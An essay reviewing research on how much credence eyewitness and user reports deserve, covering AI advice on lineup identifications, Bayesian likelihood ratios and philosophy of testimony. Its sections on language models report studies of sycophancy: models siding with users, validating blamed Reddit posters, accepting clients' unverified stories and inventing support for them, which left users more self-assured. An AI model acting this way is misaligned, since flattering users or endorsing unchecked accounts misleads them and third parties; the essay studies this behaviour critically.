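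A second experiment included mistaken witnesses, so unlike the earlier one, it measured accuracy. *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* (Kelso, 2024) reports that people could distinguish correct from incorrect identifications to some extent without help, and did better with AI advice when the witness had mentioned a feature or said they recognised the person. Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues (2025) have since published a paper on the same question, *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications*. This kind of test provides the best evidence so far that such advice can help.

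But in Kelso's experiment, the advice made no difference when the witness's reason was that the person looked familiar. This exception matters in practice because a face can also look familiar from an earlier photograph or lineup.

### AI as judge, adviser or teacher

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Eyewitness Identification Accuracy* (Smith, Ayala and Ying, 2024) proposes three roles for AI. AI could learn from identifications whose accuracy is known and then judge new witnesses itself. It could give its estimate to a person who makes the decision. Or people could learn from its judgements which signs of accuracy to use and how much weight to give them.

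An AI judge could combine more evidence than a person easily can. In *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, Ayala, Smith and Wells examined whether confidence, decision time and the language of witnesses' reasons distinguish accurate from inaccurate decisions better together than separately. An AI judge would still need to be tested on cases with innocent suspects before anyone relied on it, and Greenspan and her colleagues didn't do this in their experiments.

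Kelso's second experiment supports using AI as an adviser. Using it as a teacher looks harder, since Helm and Chen's participants did not clearly improve after reading a short summary of what confidence means. Helm and Chen suggest that longer training might work better. People's assessments can also improve the software. A 2024 poster abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that people who read witnesses' reasons told true recognitions from false ones better than chance, and that features taken from their assessments improved language models trained on the same task.

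How jurors respond to AI advice is a separate question from whether the advice is right. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed two experiments in which 787 and 860 people read about a murder case and gave their view of the sentence on an eight-point scale. They were told that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. Half read that the judge recommended prison, and half that the AI did. The AI was fictional. In the first experiment, any effect of who recommended prison was too small to matter by the standard Xie had set, while the second was inconclusive. Mitigating facts, such as abuse by a partner, affected the sentences more.

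The sentencing questions in these experiments had no correct answer, so the experiments measured deference to the adviser, not accuracy. The first experiment suggests that an "AI" label alone may not make people much more or less willing to follow advice. It can't show whether jurors would notice when an AI is wrong about a witness, and people may treat advice about a memory differently from advice about punishment.

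Xie also reanalysed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors discussed an alleged sexual assault with two computer-controlled jurors, who introduced false details. Details favouring the prosecution affected participants' memory of the trial more clearly than their judgements of guilt and credibility, so a juror can misremember the evidence without changing their mind about the case. An AI adviser that misstates a detail could presumably cause the same source-monitoring error.

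Language models can also act as mock jurors, but agreeing with human jurors doesn't show that a model judges witnesses accurately. A model that perfectly reproduced the verdicts of Helm and Chen's participants would accept 37% of false identifications, as they did. It might help predict what a jury will do, but it would be no better than a jury at recognising a mistaken witness. To test whether a model can recognise mistaken witnesses, researchers have to give it identifications whose accuracy they know and score its answers against the facts.

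### What the words leave out

Even an AI that reads statements better than jurors do has to work from what the witness now believes. If an officer's remark has made a mistaken witness sure, the witness will sincerely sound sure. According to the title of a 2021 paper by Kenchel and colleagues, which Greenspan cites, such feedback "distorts verbal and numeric expressions of eyewitness confidence", so asking witnesses to rate their confidence as a number as well as describe it in words doesn't solve the problem.

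In *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, Grabman (2022) applied machine-learning classifiers to statements that witnesses had made after good and poor lineup procedures. The classifiers tended to overestimate the witnesses' accuracy when the witnesses had received feedback on their choice.

This can happen even if the software reads every statement correctly. In an invented example, 100 witnesses have made a correct identification and 100 a mistaken one. Before any feedback, 60 of the correct witnesses and 10 of the mistaken ones sound highly confident, so 86% of the confident witnesses are right. An officer then tells all 200 that they did well. Now 75 correct witnesses and 40 mistaken ones sound highly confident, so only 65% of the confident witnesses are right. A classifier trained on statements made before feedback will still estimate 86%, because "I'm certain it's him" reads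 the same whether or not the witness has had feedback.

More training data would fix this only partly. A classifier trained on both kinds of statement could learn to give a lower average estimate, but its estimates would then be too low for the uncontaminated witnesses and too high for the others. It would need information about the procedure to separate the two groups. A transcript also wouldn't show that a witness had seen the suspect's photograph before the lineup, or that the suspect was the only person who fitted the description. It would leave out silences too, such as Jennifer Thompson's five minutes of hesitation over the photographs.

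The same words can also be better evidence from one person than from another. Grabman found that people who are good at recognising faces use language that better distinguishes their correct identifications from their mistakes. A short statement doesn't show how good the witness is with faces, but Helm and Chen's more accurate participants did pay attention to what witnesses said about this ability.

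Greenspan and her co-authors suggest that the police could use their model to classify a statement many years after the lineup, without the bias of knowing the case. This is an advantage over a detective who knows who the suspect is. But the approach works only if someone recorded the statement at the lineup, before the witness received any feedback. Smalarz's *Pre-Feedback Eyewitness Statements* (2016) proposes such early statements as a safeguard for people who evaluate testimony, and software needs them for the same reason.

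An AI that knows nothing about the case can't be swayed by the police's suspicions, but it also can't see that an officer praised the witness. Giving it the whole file would show it the praise but could also let the suspicions sway it. A possible solution is to have the AI rate the original statement without the file, save that rating, and only then examine how the police ran the lineup.

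## How much weight do language models give to what users tell them?

A tool that scores witness statements gives its judgment as a number. A general-purpose chatbot rarely does, so people have to infer its judgment from its replies. If a woman tells a chatbot that her manager promised her a promotion, it can acknowledge that she believes he did and accept that he did. It may also act on her report, for example by drafting a complaint that presents the promise as a fact. It can do one of these without the others. It could acknowledge her belief but stay unsure about the promise, or draft a complaint that states only what she remembers ("I recall that he offered me the post"). Most experiments measure only one of the three responses, so we can infer little about the other two from their results.

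### Acknowledging a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions. The set uses each of 1,000 statements, half true and half false, in 13 kinds of question. One kind tests whether a model can acknowledge a belief by asking, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 98.2% of these right when X was true, but only 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

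Models can get these low scores by rejecting what users say about their own beliefs, which is different from gullibility. *Belief in the Machine*, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, gives the example of a user who tells the model that they believe knuckle-cracking leads to arthritis, and then asks whether they believe it. A model that answers no because knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis is correct about the medical fact but wrong about what the user believes. A model that trusted the user too much would say yes, but would also agree that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis.

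According to Nature Asia's press release of the same name (2025), the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, were right about 91% of the time when asked to verify true or false statements. They were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one, but only 1.6% less likely when the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."). So they could distinguish a belief from the facts. The form of the question may be part of the problem, because people seldom ask a chatbot to tell them what they believe, and someone who does may want to know whether the belief is true.

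The same failure can occur with a more natural question. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. He says ChatGPT will explain that the idea is a myth and ask for more context. The correction is useful, but it doesn't answer his question.

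Newer models have replaced those in the study. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test on ten models with downloadable weights, using "believe" and 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. Models also differed widely, and newer ones were not always better. Google's Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while one of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, from 2026, acknowledged 33%.

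Nguyen and Salim attribute the failures to what they call task confusion, in which the model checks whether a statement is true when the question is whether the user believes it. They had another model classify 9,000 of the explanations given with the answers. When the statement was false, answers whose explanations fact-checked it were right 25.1% of the time, and the others 75.8%. Telling the models that their job was not fact-checking raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7% for a group of four expressions including "believe" and "think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. This is good evidence that the models can acknowledge false beliefs but often answer the wrong question.

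Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed models that most people use. On a different test, which asks what various people believe or know, recent closed models have improved greatly but still do worse than humans. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on the strictest measure, compared with 87.5 for humans and 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023.

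A model can also recognise KaBLE's false statements as false from its training. The chatbot's training doesn't cover what a manager said at a meeting last spring, so it has no fact with which to override the woman's account. It is therefore more likely to accept too much of her account than too little.

### Siding with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Researchers often study it with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which Reddit's verdict had gone against the poster. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example in which someone had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top commenter replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their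 rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention "commendable" and blamed the park.

GPT-4o and the commenter accepted the same facts. Reddit's readers also had only the poster's account, so the 51% shows that models judged users more leniently than those readers did, but not that the models were more willing to believe the story. To separate leniency from belief, researchers have to control what the model knows about the other side.

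Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour the user's side in 60 invented disputes. For each dispute, they wrote a paragraph from each party's point of view, based on the same facts. They always gave the model both paragraphs, changing only their order and which one was labelled "my side", then asked it to side with "You" or "Them". Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, leaned towards whichever side was the user's in all 60 disputes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, did so on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

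Christian and Mazor measured GPT-4.1's support for a position in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. Presenting the position as the user's own raised that support by 9.34 on average, enough to move the probability of siding with it from 1% to 99%. The facts were the same, so GPT-4.1 gave the account extra weight only because it was the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour made it lean against the user.

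Another way to test for favouritism is to ask a model to judge a dispute from each party's side in turn. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 such pairs and counts how often a model tells both people that they were not at fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that earlier work by Cheng and colleagues found models affirming both sides of a conflict in nearly half of cases. When a model sides with both people, at least one of them has probably received a verdict that depends on who was asking.

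Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like, didn't create sycophancy in at least one small open model, SmolLM3, although many researchers blame it for the tendency. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured SmolLM3 at several stages of its training. Before preference training, 62% of the model's replies validated posters whom Reddit had blamed, and afterwards 52% did.

However, a validating reply doesn't necessarily accept the user's view. A model that says "I can see why that hurt" acknowledges a feeling without saying who was right. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite critical Reddit comments to show more understanding. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time but scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy. Studies that count warm language therefore overstate how often models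 give in to users. The 51% figure from Cheng and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts explicit verdicts.

### The same story in the first and third person

If a model favours the person it is talking to, its verdict should change when the same story is told about a stranger. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 Reddit posts and four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts, well above the roughly 8% that changed when a model was given the same text again.

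Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote the posts in the first person, without the forum's usual phrases, and 21.3% of the verdicts changed, so much of the change had little to do with the switch from "I" to "the main person". With the rewritten versions, the models less often blamed only the narrator or only the other person, and more often blamed both or neither, so they did not simply become harsher towards the narrator.

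Adding a line in which the narrator defended themselves raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across all the posts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his question about whether he was at fault, three of the four models changed their verdict from blaming nobody to blaming him. So these models didn't just adopt whatever opinion the narrator stated.

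The instructions to the models mattered more than the narration. In a sample chosen to include different kinds of verdict, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to pick a verdict. When they received only the post, with no instructions, this fell to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. The second set of figures is less exact because another model had to infer the verdicts from free-form replies. But people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel seldom ask it to choose from a list of verdicts, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they experience.

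Isley and colleagues tested much newer models on first- and third-person versions of posts whose writers Reddit had blamed. Each pair of replies scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and 0.5 if the blame was the same. An average above 0.5 means the model favours the person asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed almost no favouritism. Meta's older Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, which means the share of pairs in which it blamed the poster more in the third-person version was 12 percentage points higher than the share in which it blamed the poster less.

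Asking the models for a more understanding tone brought back some favouritism, raising Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead answered first and then reworded their answers, the scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

On this evidence, the best models of 2026 seem much less partial to the asker than those from 2025, although no study has given both generations the same test. But a model can score exactly 0.5 and still accept everything the poster writes, because both versions contain only the facts the poster chose and neither includes the other person's side. The score measures whether a model judges the user as it would a stranger, but not whether it doubts what either one says.

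### Confidence, sources and "we"

The wording of a claim can also change how readily a model accepts it. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open-weight models roughly 42,000 trivia and science questions, adding a right or wrong answer that the user supposedly favoured and phrasing that opinion in 21 ways. Every model did better when the suggested answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better.

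Models gave the least weight to statements of the form "I am not very sure that the answer is X". Users' claims to be experts made almost no difference, with accuracy varying by at most 2 percentage points. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also reports that claimed expertise had almost no effect. Models were influenced more when the user quoted an expert, and a wrong answer attributed to the expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

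The largest drop, from 57% to 28%, came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues treat this as the strongest trigger of sycophancy, but the result is ambiguous, because someone who has just been told this can correctly reply "X" without believing it. As in KaBLE, the question is about a belief, but here a literal answer is scored as a factual error.

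Grammatical person also matters for opinions. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. In KaBLE, models were especially likely to reject the user's own false beliefs, but the same model could make both mistakes because they are different errors. The KaBLE error occurs when the model's knowledge of the facts interferes with its answer about what the user believes, while sycophancy occurs when the user's belief interferes with the model's answer about the facts.

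These experiments used trivia questions, which a model may already be able to answer. They can't show how much the wording would matter when a user describes a private event, because the model then has no prior answer to compare with the user's account.

### Acting on an unchecked story

*DLawBench* (2026), a test in which models play lawyers who interview clients, found that the models often accepted the client's unverified story and then used real legal knowledge to support it. A typical memo covered the client's facts well but failed to correct the disputed ones. Some models also invented support for the client's case. The result can look more convincing than the client's story alone because the legal reasoning is sound, even though nobody has checked the facts it relies on.

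Models also tend to go beyond a user's report by settling what a situation meant when the description leaves it unclear. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a small study of ambiguous social situations, reports that only nine of 72 replies from GPT, Gemini and Claude models kept the ambiguity open. The others moved towards one reading of events, which sometimes wasn't the user's.

A model's agreement can then affect what the user says next. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Afterwards, those whose chatbot was sycophantic rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot was not, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment didn't test whether they remembered the conflict differently, but a later listener would hear a more self-assured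 account.

### Language models as lie detectors

In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) asked two of Google's Gemini models to judge whether people were lying, in cases where the truth was known. In interviews about cheating, the models tended to judge that people were lying, so they recognised about 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the truthful statements. But when the statements were about friends, the models believed most speakers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

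The tool judges 86% of lies correctly but only 20% of honest statements, so it accuses four honest people out of five. If half of the statements are lies, its average accuracy is 53%, which is close to guessing, but a tool that guesses would be wrong about liars and honest people equally often. The table compares this tool with two hypothetical ones that have the same average.

| Tool | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | Accuracy if half are lies | Accuracy if one in ten is a lie |
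|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to disbelieve | 86% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| No tendency | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Tends to believe | 20% | 86% | 53% | 79% |

Only the base rate of lies differs in the last column. At that rate, a tool that called every statement true would be right 90% of the time, better than all three, but it would catch no liars. To tell whether a model is too trusting or too suspicious, we therefore need its accuracy on true and false statements separately.

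Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest errors such as Thompson's. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 80 are correct, 18 are honest mistakes and 2 are lies. Removing the two lies raises the share of correct reports only from 80% to about 82%. Training a model on lie-detection data wouldn't help with the 18 mistakes, because such data label a statement by whether the speaker was honest. A sincere mistake is labeled truthful, so the model learns to accept it.

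### Whether the way of asking changes a model's trust

None of these experiments varied how a report was elicited and then measured whether the model gave it more or less weight. Markowitz and Levine came closest, since their models more often judged that people were lying when they were being questioned than when they were talking about friends. But the topics and the reasons for lying also differed, so the questioning may not be the cause. Seo and colleagues changed the wording of a claim, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narration and the model's instructions. Neither study told the model what someone had asked the user beforehand or how often the user had told the story.

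A direct test would be to give a model the same statement made in different circumstances. For example, a witness could say "I'm certain it's him" before anyone has commented on the choice in one version, and after an officer's praise in another. If the model assigns both statements the same probability of being right, its estimate doesn't account for how they were obtained.

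## How much credence should a report get, given how it was obtained?

A listener who knows nothing about a speaker, such as a chatbot with a new user, can either believe a report until a reason for doubt turns up or wait for a reason to trust it. Philosophers have argued about this choice since the eighteenth century, but hardly any of them deny that people learn a great deal from each other. Even David Hume, who wanted evidence before he trusted anyone, wrote that no reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from other people's reports (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*).

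### Trust by default and trust for a reason

Thomas Reid, a critic of Hume, held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge have defended the same view more recently. In Graham's wording (*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, 2018), Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, entitles a person to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks we can justify this principle without any evidence about how often people tell the truth, but Graham doubts this.

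Reid's best argument compares testimony with perception. Nobody proves that their eyes are reliable before believing what they see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Reid thought nature had equipped people for testimony in a similar way. They tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Coady adds that Hume's side asks for something impossible. Suppose I want to check that people generally tell the truth. I can ask Bill whether Alice was right, but then I need Carly to confirm that Bill is honest, and someone else to vouch for Carly. The checking is either circular or endless.

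The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker accepts much of this. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) agrees that nobody can justify testimony in general from scratch, because children learn language and most of what they know by simply trusting adults. But she argues that a hearer needs only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this claim on this occasion. Such evidence is often available, for example when the speaker's earlier statements turned out to be right. Any competent adult also knows how assertions can go wrong, so believing people without assessing them would be "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". The example of an anonymous blogger supports her view, because it would be careless to believe him just because nothing counts against him.

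Fricker's idea of trustworthiness fits eyewitness research well. Roughly, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim on a given occasion if the claim would be true were she to assert it then. This makes trustworthiness a property of a particular statement in particular circumstances, not of a person's character. Thompson was as honest when she hesitated over the photographs in 1984 as when she testified with certainty at the 1985 trial, but her hesitation was a better guide to the truth.

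Critics object that Fricker's standard is too demanding. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing that the hotel is three blocks away, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Helm and Chen's experiment also showed that people are poor at noticing false testimony. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to judge trustworthiness from a speaker's manner, but a less serious one for a listener who checks how a report came about. That listener can find a police officer's praise on a recording without being skilled at reading people.

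Jennifer Lackey takes a position between the two. She thinks a hearer needs some evidence that the speaker is reliable, but only enough to make relying on them reasonable. The speaker must also actually be reliable. Her example against pure trust is a notebook, apparently in English, that passing aliens drop. It reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no reason to doubt this but also no reason to believe it.

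On Lackey's view, a listener can do everything right and still end up with an unjustified belief. Cotton's jurors had reasons to trust Thompson, but by the time of the trial her certainty was no longer reliable. Lackey's view explains why blaming them for a bad verdict seems harsh, but it doesn't help a juror who is still deciding, because she can't directly observe whether the witness is reliable.

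### When the listener knows about contamination

The two sides disagree much less about a report that the listener knows to be contaminated. Both make an exception for defeaters, which are reasons to think a report is false or unlikely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish doubts a hearer has from doubts a hearer ought to have, given the evidence. A detective who hears a colleague praise a witness's choice, and thinks nothing of it, has no doubts but ought to have some. On either view, he is not justified in relying on the witness's certainty alone. Further evidence, such as a recording in which the witness was just as certain before the praise, can remove the problem.

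The disagreement returns when nobody knows how the report was obtained. If trust is the default, that alone is not a reason to doubt the report. But some defenders of default trust also require hearers to stay alert for reasons not to trust a report ("defeaters"). In practice this brings them close to Fricker's position, since an alert hearer would ask how the witness was questioned.

*Eyewitness Testimony, the Misinformation Effect, and Reasonable Doubt* (Bennett, 2021) summarises the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot's argument that one contaminated detail doesn't discredit the rest of a witness's report. Jurors who catch a witness in an error tend to conclude that she is lying or remembers little. Neither conclusion follows if the error came from a suggestive question. People normally absorb later information into their memories, and a witness who has absorbed a false detail may still remember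 most of the event well. A listener therefore needs a separate credence for each of the witness's claims.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The philosophical theories are about when belief is justified, and they leave open how strong it should be. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the strength:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are those before the report, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio measures the report's strength as evidence:

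**likelihood ratio = P(this report, given this elicitation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(this report, given this elicitation, if the claim is false)**

Both probabilities have to account for how the report was elicited, because the same words can be common under one way of asking and rare under another. Grünwald and Halpern explain the general point in *Updating Probabilities* with an old puzzle. Of three prisoners, A, B and C, two will die. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully answers "C". A may think his chance of survival has risen from a third to a half, because only he or B can now survive.

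Whether he is right depends on how the jailer chooses which name to give when both B and C will die. If the jailer chooses at random, A's chance of survival is still a third. If he always says "C" when he can, it is a half. If he says "C" only when he has to, A will certainly die, because the jailer would have said "B" if A were the survivor. The jailer's answer is the same and true in all three cases, but A can't work out what it means for him without knowing how the jailer chooses.

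Grünwald and Halpern show that a listener can ignore such habits only if the statement was equally likely in every situation consistent with it, and that this condition rarely holds. A witness, unlike the jailer, can be wrong, but the same reasoning applies. How much weight "I'm certain" deserves depends on how often accurate and mistaken witnesses would each say it after the same treatment.

### How much the base rate matters

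When half of lineups contain the culprit, witnesses who identify a suspect with high confidence under good conditions are right about 97% of the time. Because the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds, which are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. The least confident identifications are right about 64% of the time, a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. The table applies both ratios to other base rates, assuming that witnesses can tell culprits from innocent suspects equally well at every base rate.

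| Share of lineups that contain the culprit | Credence after a confident identification | Credence after a hesitant one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 9% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 80% | 99% | 88% |

At a base rate of 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 32 gives odds of 8 to 1, or a credence of 89%, which is almost the same as the 88% for a hesitant identification at a base rate of 80%. A listener who knows how confident the witness was, but not how the police choose their suspects, could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

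Cohen, Starns and colleagues give a more extreme case in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*. In their example, a witness with a good memory who is tested well has a likelihood ratio of 15.3. If the prior odds are only 0.01, the posterior odds are about 0.15, so the suspect is still very probably innocent. They also calculate that for credence to reach 95%, one possible reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", the base rate would have to be at least 55% for this witness and at least 81% for one with a weaker memory.

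Because base rates have such large effects, Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, argue that the base rate should count as a system variable. Police control it when they decide how much evidence they need before putting someone in a lineup. Wells and colleagues analysed many published experiments and calculated how much the base rate would have to change to match the effect of a given reform. Even fairly small changes could improve the reliability of identifications more than the reforms that psychologists have studied most.

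Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to show witnesses the faces in a lineup together or one at a time. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues on viewing distance, the likelihood ratio for picking the suspect was about 9.6 when witnesses saw the faces together and 8.0 when they saw them one at a time. At a base rate of 50%, showing the faces together helps as much as raising the base rate to 55%, which a police force might do by dropping its weakest lineups.

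Wells and colleagues also found that lineups are better at incriminating the guilty than at clearing the innocent, which fits the likelihood ratios for choices and rejections in the same experiment.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A witness has picked the suspect from a lineup. Given her choice, but not yet her confidence, the odds that he is guilty are even. She then says she is certain. On a clean first test, 60% of accurate witnesses and 5% of mistaken ones say this. After an officer has praised the choice, the figures are 80% and 40%.

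| Circumstances in which she says "certain" | Accurate witnesses who say it | Mistaken witnesses who say it | Likelihood ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean first test | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| After praise | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| Unknown, each equally likely | 70% | 22.5% | 3.1 | 76% |

Praise makes accurate witnesses say "certain" more often too, but it affects mistaken witnesses much more, as in the experiments on feedback, so the ratio falls. The same witness's "certain" deserves a credence of 92% without praise and 67% with it.

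The last row is for a listener who doesn't know whether the officer praised the witness and thinks praise is as likely as not, whether the witness is right or wrong. If an officer praises half of 200 accurate witnesses and half of 200 mistaken ones, 60 of the accurate witnesses say "certain" without praise and 80 say it with praise, for a total of 140. Of the mistaken witnesses, 5 say it without praise and 40 with it, for a total of 45. Of the 185 witnesses who say "certain", 140 are right, or 76%.

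Certainty is more common after praise, so a witness's certainty is evidence that someone praised her. In the example, 120 of the 185 certain witnesses had heard praise, so the probability of praise rises from 50% to 65% once a witness says she is certain. Averaging the two credences, which gives 79%, would therefore be a mistake, because it weights them equally.

Even a small chance of contamination lowers the credence a report should get. If the officer praises only one witness in ten, the likelihood ratio of "certain" drops from 12 to 7.3, and the credence from 92% to 88%. Mistaken witnesses rarely claim certainty on a clean test, so a few who claim it after hearing praise nearly double the number of mistaken witnesses who say they are certain.

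When a witness does not say she is certain, how her report was obtained hardly changes the credence it should get. On a clean test, 40% of accurate witnesses and 95% of mistaken ones do not say they are certain, so such a report gets a credence of 30%. After praise, the shares are 20% and 60%, and the credence is 25%. These numbers are consistent with Wixted and Wells's view that a hesitant first identification is risky however the police ran the lineup.

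### When the history is unknown

The average in the example is correct only if praise is equally common for accurate and mistaken witnesses, which may not be true. If officers instead praise 60% of the accurate witnesses and 40% of the mistaken ones, perhaps because they have other evidence against the guilty suspects, the credence is 79%. If those shares are reversed, it is 72%. Both are close to 76%, so the assumption makes little difference in this example.

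Giving praise a probability of 50% is harder to justify. Someone who has no idea how a police force works has no better reason for 50% than for 10% or 90%. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* describes keeping a lower and an upper probability instead, and remaining undecided where the information doesn't settle the matter. In the example, the listener would say only that the credence is between 67% and 92%. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes other rules for cases where nobody knows how someone selected the information they passed on.

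A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, and it is often enough to make a decision. A detective who follows up any lead that is more likely than not to be right should follow this one, whatever its history. If a court requires 95% credence, the witness's certainty can't justify a conviction even if the test was clean. The history affects the decision only when the required credence lies within the range, at 80% for example, and then it is worth some effort to learn the history. A recording is better evidence of it than the witness's own account, because witnesses often don't notice feedback, as Garrioch and Brimacombe found.

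The credence a report deserves doesn't alone determine what a court should do. Bennett considers a drastic proposal to bar convictions that depend on a single uncorroborated witness, since contamination will foreseeably lead to some wrongful convictions. The defence wouldn't have to show that anyone had misled the witness, because the possibility alone might leave reasonable doubt. Bennett rejects the ban as disproportionate and prefers to inform jurors about the misinformation effect. He argues that the right response depends on how we understand reasonable doubt and on the values behind it. That seems right, but jurors can't apply information about contamination to a particular witness unless they also know how the police questioned her.

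### Why two witnesses who have talked count for less

The same rule covers reports from several people, but each new likelihood ratio has to take the earlier reports into account. Suppose two witnesses have picked the same man on a clean test, and both say they are "certain". The odds of his guilt are again 1 to 1 before we consider their confidence. If the witnesses have never spoken to each other, we can multiply their likelihood ratios of 12 to get 144, which gives a credence of 99%.

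Now suppose the two witnesses talked first, and half of all second witnesses adopt the first one's certainty. If the man is guilty, 80% of second witnesses will say "certain" after the first has said it: the half who copy and 60% of the rest. If he is innocent, 52.5% will: the half who copy and 5% of the rest. The second statement then has a ratio of only about 1.5 instead of 12, and the credence is 95%. If every second witness copied, the second statement would add nothing and the credence would stay at 92%.

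*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, cites a survey of people who had taken part in real lineups. Most had seen the crime with others present, and over half of those had discussed it with them. After the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando, only one of 16 witnesses identified the suspect, Barry George, in the first lineup. She then shared a taxi with other witnesses and discussed the lineup with them. One of them had not been confident enough to choose anyone, but after the ride was "95% sure" that George was the man she had seen. The Court of Appeal quashed George's conviction in 2007, and a jury acquitted him at a retrial in 2008.

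Wright and colleagues conclude that the police should ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other, and should not treat those who have as independent evidence. What those witnesses said before the conversation keeps its value. Three employees saw Timothy McVeigh rent the truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing. At first, two of them thought he had been alone. After talking to the third, who confidently remembered an accomplice, they came to agree with him. The FBI now thinks the "accomplice" was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day. Counting the later statements would have given three witnesses to an accomplice, when only one of them had initially remembered him.

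Witnesses can sometimes separate their own memories from what they have heard. In an experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, people who had discussed an event with another witness marked the details they remembered only from the conversation. They marked about half of the wrong details in their accounts and believed they had seen the other half themselves. Asking witnesses about their sources therefore helps, but it misses many of the details they unknowingly took from someone else.

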